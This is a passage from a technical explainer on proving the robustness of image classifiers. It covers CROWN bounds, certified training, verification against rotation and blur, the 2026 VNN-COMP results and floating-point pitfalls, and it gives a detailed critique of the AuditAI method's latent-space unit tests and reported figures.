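Better limits reduce the need for splitting. CROWN, a method from 2018, replaces the fixed limits on each ReLU with straight lines. If the input $z$ of a ReLU lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

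$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

In the example, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so $h_1 \le (t+1)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1-t)/2$. Substituting both into the margin gives

$$m \;\ge\; 1.5 - \frac{t+1}{2} - \frac{1-t}{2} = 0.5.$$

This proves the specification without splitting. Both limits are formulas in $t$, so the two terms in $t$ cancel. In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the margin, replacing each layer of ReLUs with lines until the bound depends only on the input.

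The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line also affects the computed limit. Suppose the margin were $h_1 - 0.5t + 0.1$, which has a minimum of 0.1 at $t = 0$. With $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$, the computed limit is −0.4. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the terms in $t$ cancel and the limit equals the true minimum, 0.1. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to a search for good slopes, and the β to a way of including the conditions from earlier splits in the bounds. The tool runs many subproblems at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

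### Training a network so that proofs succeed

The network's weights also affect how tight the bounds are. In certified training, developers compute the bounds during training and penalise the network when the bounds are too loose to prove that it gives the right answer. The resulting network is easier to verify but usually less accurate on unchanged images.

Ladner and colleagues report figures for six image classifiers trained with a recent method of this kind, each checked by α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. When each colour value in a CIFAR-10 photo could change by up to 2/255 of the full scale, one classifier had an accuracy of 83.5% on clean photos and a verified accuracy of 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, a classifier of the same design had a clean accuracy of 57.2% and a verified accuracy of 35.5%. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers get well over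 90% of clean photos right, so certified training lowers accuracy considerably.

Even these networks can be too hard to verify. A wider version of the first classifier had a lower verified accuracy than the narrower one (60.3% compared with 66.0%), but α,β-CROWN also ran out of time on more of its photos (14.3% compared with 6.6%). The true share of robust photos is therefore between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider network and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower one, so the results don't show which is more robust.

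### Making the variation the input to the proof

These figures concern pixels that change independently, which is not how light behaves. Suppose an image has two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.4, and a classifier answers A when the first pixel is brighter and B otherwise. A brightness shift $s$ of up to 0.15 in either direction changes both pixels equally, and

$$(0.6 + s) - (0.4 + s) = 0.2,$$

so the answer is A at every brightness. If each pixel may change by 0.15 separately, the first can fall to 0.45 while the second rises to 0.55, and the answer becomes B. A verifier would correctly report this counterexample, but no change in brightness could produce it.

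The proof should therefore start from $s$ rather than the pixels. An extra first layer, like those that CAISAR adds, usually does this by turning $s$ into the changed image. Having a single input also makes it practical to split the input range.

Adding the layer isn't enough if the verifier uses only intervals. Such a verifier would compute $[0.45, 0.75]$ for the first pixel and $[0.25, 0.55]$ for the second, and conclude that the difference could be as low as −0.1. Linear bounds keep both pixels as formulas in $s$ and give a lower bound of 0.2.

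Some variations make the extra layer harder to build than others. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) divides image changes into point transformations, convolutions and geometric transformations. In a point transformation, a pixel's new value depends only on its old one. In a convolution, it also depends on the neighbouring pixels. Geometric transformations move pixels.

### Brightness and contrast

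Point transformations are the easiest to encode. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes a change in contrast and brightness as replacing each pixel value $p$ with $\psi p + \varphi$, where $\psi$ sets the contrast and $\varphi$ the brightness. Since $p$ is known, the new value is linear in $\psi$ and $\varphi$, and an ordinary network layer can compute it exactly. If the result can leave the valid range from 0 to 1, two ReLUs clip it, since $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ equals $x$ between 0 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it.

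### Blur and camera shake

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The table of weights is called a kernel. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, make the kernel linear in a strength parameter for box blur, sharpening and camera shake. To see why this helps, let $z$ run from 0 (the original image) to 1 (full blur). If a pixel has the value 0.9 and the average of its neighbourhood is 0.5, its value at strength $z$ is

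$$(1 - z) \times 0.9 + z \times 0.5 = 0.9 - 0.4z,$$

which is again linear. Brückner and Lomuscio also split the range of $z$ into parts. They proved robustness on several standard benchmarks where the method they compared with could not prove anything, and they believe theirs is the first method to cover camera shake.

Real photos often have both blur and noise. VeriDou, a tool from *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026), covers them in one proof by allowing a convolution and independent changes to each pixel.

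Some blur simulations use operations that verifiers don't support. *veriFIRE* (2026) deals with an industrial wildfire detector whose manufacturer uses such a simulation. It trains a small network to imitate the simulation and places this network in front of the detector. The imitation network's four inputs are two position offsets, blur strength and target intensity. The paper treats the imitation error as negligible compared with sensor noise. That is reasonable for engineering purposes, but the proof covers only images that the imitation can produce. Covering the manufacturer's simulation too would require a guaranteed limit on the error, which could be added to the specification as an extra change to each pixel.

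### Rotation

Rotating a photo by an angle $\theta$ is harder to encode. With coordinates measured from the centre, the pixel at $(i, j)$ in the rotated photo takes its value from the point

$$(i\cos\theta + j\sin\theta,\; -i\sin\theta + j\cos\theta)$$

in the original. This point usually falls between pixels, so the software averages the nearest four, giving more weight to closer ones. As $\theta$ increases, the point moves past one pixel after another, and the resulting value follows a curve with many bends.

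A tool called Semantify-NN writes every step of this calculation as a network operation, including the sines and cosines, and bounds the steps one at a time. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, explain that the errors from the individual steps often make the final bounds loose. An alternative called DeepG treats the whole path from the angle to a pixel's value as a single function $g(\theta)$ and looks for two lines that enclose it:

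$$\underline{A}\theta + \underline{B} \;\le\; g(\theta) \;\le\; \overline{A}\theta + \overline{B}.$$

To find the lower line, DeepG computes the pixel's value at sample angles and fits a line as close as possible below these points. The curve could still dip below the line between samples, so DeepG calculates how quickly the gap between curve and line can change and lowers the line enough to rule this out. Suppose the gap is 0.002 in the middle of a stretch 0.1 degrees wide and can change by at most 0.1 per degree. At the edge of the stretch, 0.05 degrees away, the gap could shrink by 0.005, so DeepG would lower the line by 0.003. DeepG finds the upper line the same way, and a verifier such as CROWN then uses both lines.

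Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, built a faster version called Super-DeepG that handles all pixels at once on a GPU. They tested one network on 100 handwritten digits. The network classified 98 of the upright digits correctly, and Super-DeepG proved that it classified all 98 correctly at every angle within 30 degrees of upright. This took 0.4 seconds per digit, while DeepG took 211 seconds on an ordinary processor. Both tools divided the range into 60 1-degree parts. With 6-degree parts, they could prove correct classification across the range for only 86 digits.

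Their results also show how much more can be proved with linear bounds than with intervals. For CIFAR-10 photos rotated by up to 10 degrees, FGV, a fast tool based on intervals, proved the specification for 23% of the photos after dividing the range into a million parts. Using ten million parts didn't help. Super-DeepG proved it for 65% with 20 parts. On networks trained for FGV, however, the two tools proved about the same share, and FGV was much faster on digits. Certified training can thus make up for loose bounds if the auditor can influence how the developers train the network.

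Specifications are harder to prove for larger photos. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Super-DeepG proved the specification for 18% of the test photos, covering every rotation of up to 5 degrees, with a network that had no special training for rotation.

These proofs cover a photo that rotates in its own plane. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends the approach to a camera that turns or moves in three dimensions, using formulas that are exact for flat scenes. The turns go up to 5 degrees. When the camera rolls, which has the same effect as rotating the photo, the verifier proved robustness in 61% of cases for digits and 69% for CIFAR-10. When the camera turns sideways, the figures were 25% and 7%. The verifier proved no cases for traffic signs under any of the six camera movements tested, but it timed out 178 times, so some of these signs may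 be robust.

Head turns are harder still to handle because a face isn't flat, and turning it reveals parts the original photo doesn't show. To prove a specification for every head angle within 30 degrees of the camera, an auditor needs some other model of how the face changes, such as an image generator whose latent space supplies the inputs to the proof.

### Finding the largest range that a verifier can prove

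An auditor can search for the largest range over which the verifier can prove the specification, instead of fixing a range in advance. A common method is binary search, which *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses to find the largest provable limit on pixel changes. For a rotation, the auditor might first try 0 to 30 degrees. If the proof fails, the auditor tries 0 to 15, then 0 to 22.5 if that succeeds or 0 to 7.5 if it doesn't, and so on. After eight halvings, the auditor knows the largest provable angle to within about 0.1 degrees.

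Finding the largest provable angle for every test image gives the verified accuracy for all end points. If $r_i$ is the largest angle proved for image $i$, with $r_i$ undefined for images that the classifier gets wrong, the verified accuracy up to $b$ degrees is the share of images with $r_i \ge b$. A failed proof doesn't mean that the classifier makes a mistake just beyond $r_i$, so a useful report would also give the smallest angle with a known counterexample. If the proof reaches 22 degrees and the first known error is at 27, the range in between is undecided.

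The auditor should start at zero change and count the proved range only up to the first gap. In one experiment, *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* divided the range of rotations from −40 to 40 degrees into 200 parts. The verifier proved the specification for 82.1% of the parts, but it proved all 200 parts for only 15% of the digits. Reporting 82.1% as the result would greatly overstate what a user can rely on.

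### The 2026 verification competition

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, gives the best overview of what verifiers can do. All entrants run on rented machines of equal cost, and for most benchmarks the time limits add up to about six hours. The organisers total each tool's points and penalties on each benchmark, then rescale the totals so that the best tool gets 100. This gives a benchmark with 12 problems the same weight as one with 1,080. Tools get no extra points for speed. A benchmark belongs to the regular track if at least half of the entrants vote for it.

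Thirteen tools took part in 2026, up from seven in the final results of 2025. These were the top five in the regular track, where the maximum score was 2,400:

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |

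α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues placed NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. Vibecheck is new. Its two developers produced it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and the organisers found no incorrect answers from it. α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT solved 89% of the problems in a benchmark on sentence classification but scored zero on it because of 86 penalties.

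α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, or 94%, and all 245 in the extended track. These totals say little about large networks. Nearly a third of the regular problems come from the sentence benchmark, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters (weights and similar settings). α,β-CROWN's results on image classifiers were more mixed:

| Networks | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
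|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual networks (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Binary networks (traffic signs) | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The percentages in such a table are not verified accuracies, because the organisers of several benchmarks removed easy problems beforehand. For the transformers, they also removed problems with known counterexamples, which makes it hard to judge the result of a tool called ACT. It reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks because, under the rules, a proof counts as correct unless somebody refutes it. But ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, and the transformer benchmark's proposers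 warn that it may not expose unsound tools.

### How far proof is from the largest models

VGG16, a network from 2014, is by far the largest image classifier in the competition. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of the VGG16 problems, which is impressive, although some of them allow only a single pixel to change. The largest version of DINOv3, the image model with the best ImageNet-C score quoted earlier, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many as VGG16.

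DINOv3's architecture also makes it hard to verify. It is a transformer, and transformers multiply computed values by each other and apply softmax inside the network, so a verifier has to bound more complicated functions than ReLU. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and about one hundred-thousandth as many parameters as DINOv3. Even though each colour value could change by only 1/255, the winner failed to solve 77 of the 200 problems. For models of DINOv3's size, auditors have to rely on testing and on statistical guarantees from samples, including randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and takes a vote among the results.

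The ranges are also small. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera turns or moves slightly inside a room, which is the closest the competition comes to a turning head. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems, 93 of them with proofs. But Ladner and colleagues give 0.00025 degrees as an example of the range, and 30 degrees is 120,000 times as large. The specifications also set separate limits for each pixel, so they include many images that no camera movement could produce. The proofs for rotated digits show that much larger ranges are possible when the angle itself is the input and the network is small.

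### Proofs about exact numbers and networks that round

Most proofs ignore the rounding that occurs when a computer runs the network with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. Consider the sum

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}.$$

The exact value of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 1. Szász and colleagues point out that a computer gets 1 in the 64-bit format but 0 in the 32-bit format, because $2^{24} + 1$ has too many digits for the 32-bit format and is rounded to $2^{24}$. The order also matters, since $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ is 1 in both formats. If a network's margin were the first sum minus 0.5, a verifier using exact arithmetic could prove that the margin is 0.5, while the network running in the 32-bit format computed −0.5 and gave the wrong answer.

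Ordinary networks rarely contain such extreme sums, and rounding usually shifts their scores only slightly. An auditor can allow for these shifts by requiring the proved margin to exceed a small positive number instead of zero, but this does not protect against a developer who builds a network to exploit rounding.

Szász and colleagues stress that using exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve the problem, because the proof would still be about the exact formula. Many verifiers round their limits outwards so that the limits are certain to contain the exact value, but the value computed by the network in use can still fall outside them. A proof about the network in use must account for the number format and every order in which the machine might add the numbers. On parallel hardware, this order can change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic,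 whose rounding error has a known limit, as a possible solution.

Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies general software verifiers that model floating-point arithmetic. These verifiers do not scale well to large networks, so developers have to choose between testing and proofs that ignore rounding.

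### Checking counterexamples

Rounding also makes it harder to decide whether a reported counterexample is real. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell outside the specification's limits by up to a small tolerance. Suppose a pixel had to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, and the classifier was right everywhere in that range but wrong at 0.6000001. One tool could correctly prove the specification while another received credit for reporting that value as a counterexample.

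In 2026, the organisers required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. They ran the network on each submitted input with fixed versions of the software, and judged the resulting scores in one of three ways:

- If the scores violate the requirement exactly, the counterexample is correct. It earns full points, and any tool that reported a proof for the same problem is penalised.
- If they violate it only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against tools that reported a proof.
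- Otherwise, the counterexample is incorrect.

For example, if the wrong class leads by 0.01, the counterexample is correct. If the right class leads by 0.00005, the input falls into the tolerance category, since the tool's scores may differ slightly from the organisers'.

Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise. The reference run also rounds its numbers, so a counterexample very close to the boundary could be correct with one version of the software but not with another. Fixing the versions ensures that anyone who repeats the check gets the same verdict, but that verdict may not hold on the machine where the classifier will run.

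## AuditAI's unit tests for semantic variation

None of the proofs described so far covers changes such as a turning head. In AuditAI, Bharadhwaj and colleagues represent such changes with a generative model, which produces images from lists of numbers called codes. The space of all possible codes is the model's latent space. In a well-organised latent space, changing one number turns the head and changing another widens the smile. A verifier can then prove a result for a range of values of one such number, rather than for a range of pixel values.

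In software, a unit test is a small automated check of one part of a program. In AuditAI, the auditor runs a series of unit tests, each of which checks one requirement under one kind of variation. Bharadhwaj and colleagues took the idea from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for predicting how a system could fail. They first presented AuditAI at a 2021 workshop on socially responsible machine learning.

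### The formal unit test

For unit test $i$ and a classifier $f$, the formal requirement is

$$F(x,y) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } e_i(x) \in S_i, \text{ where } y = f(x).$$

The encoder $e_i$ measures the variation in an image $x$, $S_i$ is the range, and $F$ expresses what the output must satisfy. In the glasses example, $e_i(x)$ is the head angle and $S_i$ contains all angles below 30 degrees. The classifier produces a single score, where zero or less means "glasses" and more than zero means "no glasses". The condition is

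$$F(x,y) = -f(x)\,f(x_0) \le 0,$$

where $x_0$ is the same face seen straight on. If the two scores are −2 and −0.5, $F$ is −1 and the test passes. If they are −2 and 0.5, the answer has changed, $F$ is 1 and the test fails.

This formula doesn't express the paper's standard example of a requirement, "accuracy over 95%". It contains no threshold, and because it must hold "for every $x$", a single error in a million photos would violate it.

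The experiments use yet another requirement, a limit on the verified error. With a threshold of 95%, a unit test passes if the verified error is at most 0.05. This is the stricter reading of the threshold, under which at least 95% of images must be classified correctly at every severity.

### Leaving the image out of the proof

Bharadhwaj and colleagues first describe a version that would work on any finished classifier. Suppose the auditor has a generator that can redraw a face at any angle. The verifier picks a range of angles, bounds the values each generated pixel could take over that range, and passes these bounds through the classifier. It then repeats this with other ranges to find the largest one it can verify.

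They argue that it is unrealistic to assume the auditor has such a generator, and that bounds on the pixels would include far more images than the generator can produce. The provable range might then shrink to about 1 degree, too small to be useful. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* adds that image generators usually end in S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, while most verification methods expect networks built from piecewise-linear functions.

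AuditAI therefore keeps the image out of the calculation. A shared encoder $e$ turns the photo $x$ into a code $z_0 = e(x)$, which goes to two networks. One is the rest of the classifier, $f_d$, which produces the answer. The other is the generator, which redraws the photo. The verifier lets one part of the code vary,

$$S_i = \{z : \|z_i - z_{0,i}\| \le \varepsilon\},$$

keeps the rest fixed, and computes bounds through $f_d$ only. The number $\varepsilon$ is the latent radius. The generator plays no part in the proof, but it lets people see what a change in the code looks like.

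The paper states that a thorough audit needs a clear separation between development and testing, but it relaxes that separation to make the proofs work. The designer has to build the classifier on the shared encoder and train it with the auditor's specifications in mind. An auditor can't use this version of AuditAI on a finished classifier of another design. Whoever trains the encoder also determines what counts as a change in pose, so the auditor should check the encoder independently or supply it.

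### Training with three goals

The training loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \gamma L_{\text{spec}} + \delta L_{\text{gen}}.$$

The first term, $L_{\text{task}}$, penalises wrong answers on ordinary images. The last, $L_{\text{gen}}$, is the generative model's loss, which is meant to keep the codes meaningful. The weights $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set the balance between the terms.

The middle part, $L_{\text{spec}}$, makes this certified training. It is the usual classification loss, computed from the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. Suppose a photo shows glasses, and the unchanged code gives scores of 2.0 for "glasses" and 0.6 for "no glasses". Softmax gives the correct class 80%, and the loss is $-\ln 0.80 = 0.22$. If the bounds over the whole radius are 1.5 to 2.5 for "glasses" and 0.2 to 1.0 for "no glasses",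 the worst case is 1.5 against 1.0. The correct class gets 62%, and the loss is 0.47. This photo counts as verified because 1.5 is greater than 1.0, but training continues to widen the gap.

The bounds come from CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with the linear bounds of CROWN. In the experiments, $f_d$ has only five layers. Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained it for 100 passes through the data for each radius, leaving out the bounds for the first five. Each run took 7 to 8 hours on one graphics processor. The generators were GANs, networks trained to produce images that a second network misclassifies as real. Most GANs have no encoder, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues fitted one to each finished generator, except for ImageNet, where the model already had one.

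The paper's theorem states that the auditor can always generate a proof for checking the specification. In an NVIDIA blog post, Bharadhwaj and colleagues go further and promise a proof of whether the specification is true or false. But according to the paper's appendix, the verifier can reject a true specification if its bounds are too loose, so the method is sound but incomplete. The true share of robust codes may therefore be higher than the reported one. With only five layers to check, a branch-and-bound tool might settle many of the unproven cases.

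### Results for X-rays, faces and towers

The X-ray experiments use CheXpert, a collection of about 200,000 chest X-rays. Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained separate classifiers to detect pneumonia, edema (excess fluid) and fractures. For faces, the task was to detect glasses in photos from FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 portraits, while the pose or the expression changed. For towers, it was to detect vegetation in 50,000 photos from the LSUN collection, while the clouds or the brightness changed. The verified errors, averaged over four training runs, were:

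| Unit test | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays: pneumonia | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.51 (4.0) |
| X-rays: edema | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.55 (4.0) |
| X-rays: fracture | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.52 (4.0) |
| Faces: pose | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.53 (3.0) |
| Faces: expression | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.56 (3.0) |
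| Towers: clouds | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.51 (3.0) |
| Towers: brightness | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.54 (3.0) |

If the requirement is 95% verified accuracy, the pneumonia classifier passes at a radius of 0.5, where it reaches 98%, but fails at 1.0 (88%), 1.5 (76%) and 2.0 (57%). The largest radius at which it could pass lies between 0.5 and 1.0, and the auditor would have to test values in between to find it. The other six tests also pass only at 0.5. If the requirement were 85%, five of the seven tests would pass at 1.0, and pose and brightness would fail.

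The figures at the largest radii are worse than they may look, because each task has only two classes. A classifier that always gave the same answer would be perfectly stable, and on a test set with equal numbers of both classes its verified error would be 0.50.

Each column also describes different classifiers, because Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained a new one for every radius. A user receives a single classifier and needs to know how it performs at several radii. The appendix reports this for faces and towers, using classifiers trained at a radius of 1.0. For pose, the verified error was 0.005 at a radius of 0.5, 0.20 at 1.0, 0.39 at 1.5 and 0.51 at 2.0, close to the figures in the table. Averages over training runs can also hide a failure. The fracture test at a radius of 0.5 has a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so one of the four classifiers may well have exceeded 0.05.

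The radii have no everyday units. The paper describes 0.5 as 25% of a "nominal value" of 2.0, but it doesn't convert the result for pose into degrees, so the pose test can't show whether the classifier works "within 30 degrees of the camera". An auditor could estimate this range in degrees by generating faces at its two ends and measuring the head angles with a separate tool. The X-ray tests are even harder to interpret, because each is named after the condition that the classifier looks for rather than a factor that varies.

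### Results for ImageNet

The ImageNet experiment covers 100 of the 1,000 classes, with one unit test per class. Changing the code produces other images of the same class, such as a hen looking left instead of right, and the classifier must still recognise the class. Here, too, the changes are not limited to a single factor.

| Verified error | Radius 0.005 | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.015 | Radius 0.02 | Radius 0.05 |
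|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 100 classes | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Best class | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Worst class | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

No class meets a 95% requirement at any of these radii, since even the best one has a verified error of 0.07 at the smallest radius. Results also vary across classes, which is a good reason to use separate unit tests. At the smallest radius, verified accuracy averages 80% but is only 59% for one class.

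The paper claims that AuditAI's ImageNet classifiers tolerate 25% larger pixel changes than classifiers with pixel-based certified training. The results section makes this comparison at a verified error of 0.88, which is a verified accuracy of 12%, but the introduction says it holds "for the same overall verified accuracy of 88%". The results section must be right, because the average verified accuracy is only 80% even at the smallest radius. The project's web page, *audit ai*, repeats the 88% figure.

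The 25% doesn't match the results section either, which reports pixel changes that are 20% larger at a verified error of 0.88 and 17% larger at 0.50. The advantage looks much larger when measured in the latent space. At a verified error of 0.88, AuditAI covers changes of 20% of the codes' typical size, while the pixel-based method covers 0.21%. At 0.50, the figures are 12% and 0.14%.

The two methods cover different images, so a proof from one doesn't imply a proof from the other, and a larger distance isn't necessarily a stronger guarantee. Turned heads fall within the latent range but differ from the original in far more pixels than the pixel-based range allows, and the pixel-based range includes random speckle that the generator would never produce.

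### X-rays from another source

Hospitals may use a classifier on X-rays from different machines and patients than those in the training data. To test how classifiers handle this change, Bharadhwaj and colleagues took classifiers trained on CheXpert with a radius of 1.0 and ran them on 5,000 X-rays from a separate collection published by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

| Condition and method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
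|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, pixel-based | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Pneumonia, AuditAI | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Edema, pixel-based | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Edema, AuditAI | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

AuditAI did 4 to 5 points better on every measure. The standard deviations are 3 to 5 points, so any single difference could be due to chance, although all six differences favor AuditAI.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute the gain to AuditAI's larger verified ranges, which make a new image more likely to fall inside one. They don't report how many of the 5,000 images did, or whether the classifiers were more accurate on those. Another possible explanation is that AuditAI's classifiers benefited from the generative model, which was trained on all the CheXpert images. The figures measure ordinary accuracy on unchanged images, so they don't test the proofs.

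The generator behind the shared encoder was trained on all of CheXpert, including the fifth of the images held out to test the classifiers. The verified errors reported earlier for CheXpert could therefore be lower than they would be on new X-rays from the same hospitals. An auditor should keep test images out of the training data for every part of the model, including parts that learn without labels.

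### Checking latent proofs against pixel changes

AuditAI's proofs about latent codes should also protect against real changes in brightness, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested this on tower photos by changing the brightness of the pixels directly. They took 1,000 images that AuditAI had verified and used CROWN-IBP to determine which ones an attacker could still break with pixel changes. They count 96 images as open to attack at a radius of 0.5 and 85 at a radius of 1.5. They conclude that the proofs also hold for real pixel changes.

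A failed CROWN-IBP proof doesn't show that an attack exists, because the bounds may just be too loose. An attacker could therefore succeed on anywhere from none to all of the 96 images. Running an attack on them would have narrowed this range.

The other 904 images have a proof in pixels as well as in codes, which is encouraging. How encouraging this is depends on how far the pixels could change, which the paper doesn't state. The undecided images also matter for a 95% requirement. The brightness test has a verified accuracy of 99% at this radius, but if 9.6% of the verified images failed under real changes in brightness, only about 89.5% of all images would be safe, and the classifier would miss the requirement.

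### Are the generated images realistic?

At a large radius, the generator may produce images that could never occur, and proofs about such images are of little use. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare real and generated chest X-rays. The workers saw each pair for 2 seconds and then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic image. The researchers collected 2,000 judgements for each radius.

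Up to a radius of 1.0, the workers picked the real X-ray about half the time, as they would by guessing. At radii of 4.0 and above, they were right more than 70% of the time. Bharadhwaj and colleagues recommend leaving such radii out of the spec sheet. The rule is sensible, and the pneumonia test would satisfy it at its one passing radius.

The participants, however, were experienced Mechanical Turk workers who were paid 50 cents for every ten pairs and weren't chosen for medical knowledge, so a radiologist might notice errors that they missed. A realistic image can also have the wrong label. If changing the code removes the signs of pneumonia, the specification still requires the answer "pneumonia", and a proof that the classifier meets the specification shows that it is wrong about that image.

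Bharadhwaj and colleagues separately checked whether the generated X-rays matched their intended labels by running an existing pneumonia detector on 1,000 of them at each of four radii. The detector's output matched the intended label 85% of the time at radius 0.5, 84% at 1.0, 81% at 1.5 and 75% at 2.0. Even at the smallest radius, 15% were mismatches, though the paper calls the images "highly reliable". Without the detector's accuracy on comparable real X-rays, we can't tell whether the detector or the generator caused the mismatches. If a third of the mismatches at the smallest radius came from wrong labels, 5% of the generated images there would be mislabelled, which is the entire error allowance in a 95% requirement.

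### What the encoder can get wrong

The proof starts at the code, so it doesn't cover the step from the photo to the code. An error in that step can make a valid proof useless. Suppose a code consists of two numbers, one for pose and one for glasses, and the classifier outputs "glasses" whenever the second number is above zero. The output doesn't depend on pose, so a verifier can prove that changing the pose never changes the output, at any radius.

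Suppose the encoder gives a photo of a woman with glasses the code $(0, 0.8)$ when she faces the camera and $(1.2, -0.1)$ when she turns her head by 25 degrees. The classifier misses her glasses in the second photo. The proof covers the code $(1.2, 0.8)$, which a perfect encoder would have produced for that photo, but this encoder does not produce it.

Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, call this an incomplete encoding, meaning that images with the intended variation have codes outside the verified set. An encoding can also be loose, when codes inside the set belong to images without the intended variation. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) gives a reason to expect looseness. It reports that two nearby codes in the image generator BigGAN can produce images with sharply different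 content, so a small radius does not guarantee a small change in meaning.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that AuditAI doesn't need a perfect generative model, only a latent space that an encoder can reach. The calculation never uses the generator, but the auditor needs it to interpret the result, because it provides the only evidence that a particular number in the latent code represents pose. Photographing people at known angles would provide better evidence. If only the pose number changes much as a person turns, the proof is relevant to real photos. If the number representing glasses also changes, the auditor needs to verify a larger set of codes or train a better encoder.

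### The range on the spec sheet

Each proof applies to the surroundings of one image's code, and a user needs to know whether the classifier is reliable on a new photo. The spec sheet therefore gives one overall range for each unit test. Bharadhwaj and colleagues take the range $z_{0,i} \pm \varepsilon$ around every training image, average the lower and upper ends, and widen the result by one standard deviation on each side. Adding the same $\varepsilon$ to every code doesn't change the standard deviation, so their formula simplifies to

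$$[\,\mu_i - \sigma_i - \varepsilon,\;\; \mu_i + \sigma_i + \varepsilon\,],$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the relevant number over the training images. The user encodes the new photo and checks whether its number lies in this range.

A photo can pass this check without being covered by any proof. Suppose half the training faces have a pose number of −2 and the other half 2, because everyone is looking to one side or the other. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2, so with a radius of 0.5 the overall range runs from −2.5 to 2.5. The proofs cover only −2.5 to −1.5 and 1.5 to 2.5. A face looking straight at the camera, with a pose number of 0, is inside the range on the spec sheet but far outside both intervals covered by the proofs.

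Each proof varies the pose and keeps the rest of the code fixed at the values of one training image. A new person's code differs in other respects, so no proof about someone else's face applies to theirs, even if their pose number is between 1.5 and 2.5.

The formula also includes every training image, whether or not the verifier proved anything about it. If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, a radius of 0.5 gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5, and a radius of 4.0 gives a range of −5 to 5. The second range covers practically every photo, although the pneumonia test had a verified error of 0.51 at that radius. The range therefore widens as the evidence for it gets weaker. The spec sheet also lists results for different radii, so users can spot this problem, but only if they read the range and the verified error together.

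The verified error is informative even without the overall range. If 98% of test images have a proof, about 98% of new images from the same source should have one too. For a particular photo, the user could compute the bounds around its code, which takes little time with only five layers. This would show whether the classifier's answer is stable within the radius, but not whether it is correct.

### Limitations and later work

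Bharadhwaj and colleagues consider the generative model a main limitation because a unit test is only as easy to interpret as the model's latent space. They also want domain experts to be more involved, to counter biased data and human error. In AuditAI, these experts contribute only indirectly, through the choice of data for the generator. All the experiments concern image classifiers, and the researchers hope others will develop similar tools for language models and decision-making systems.

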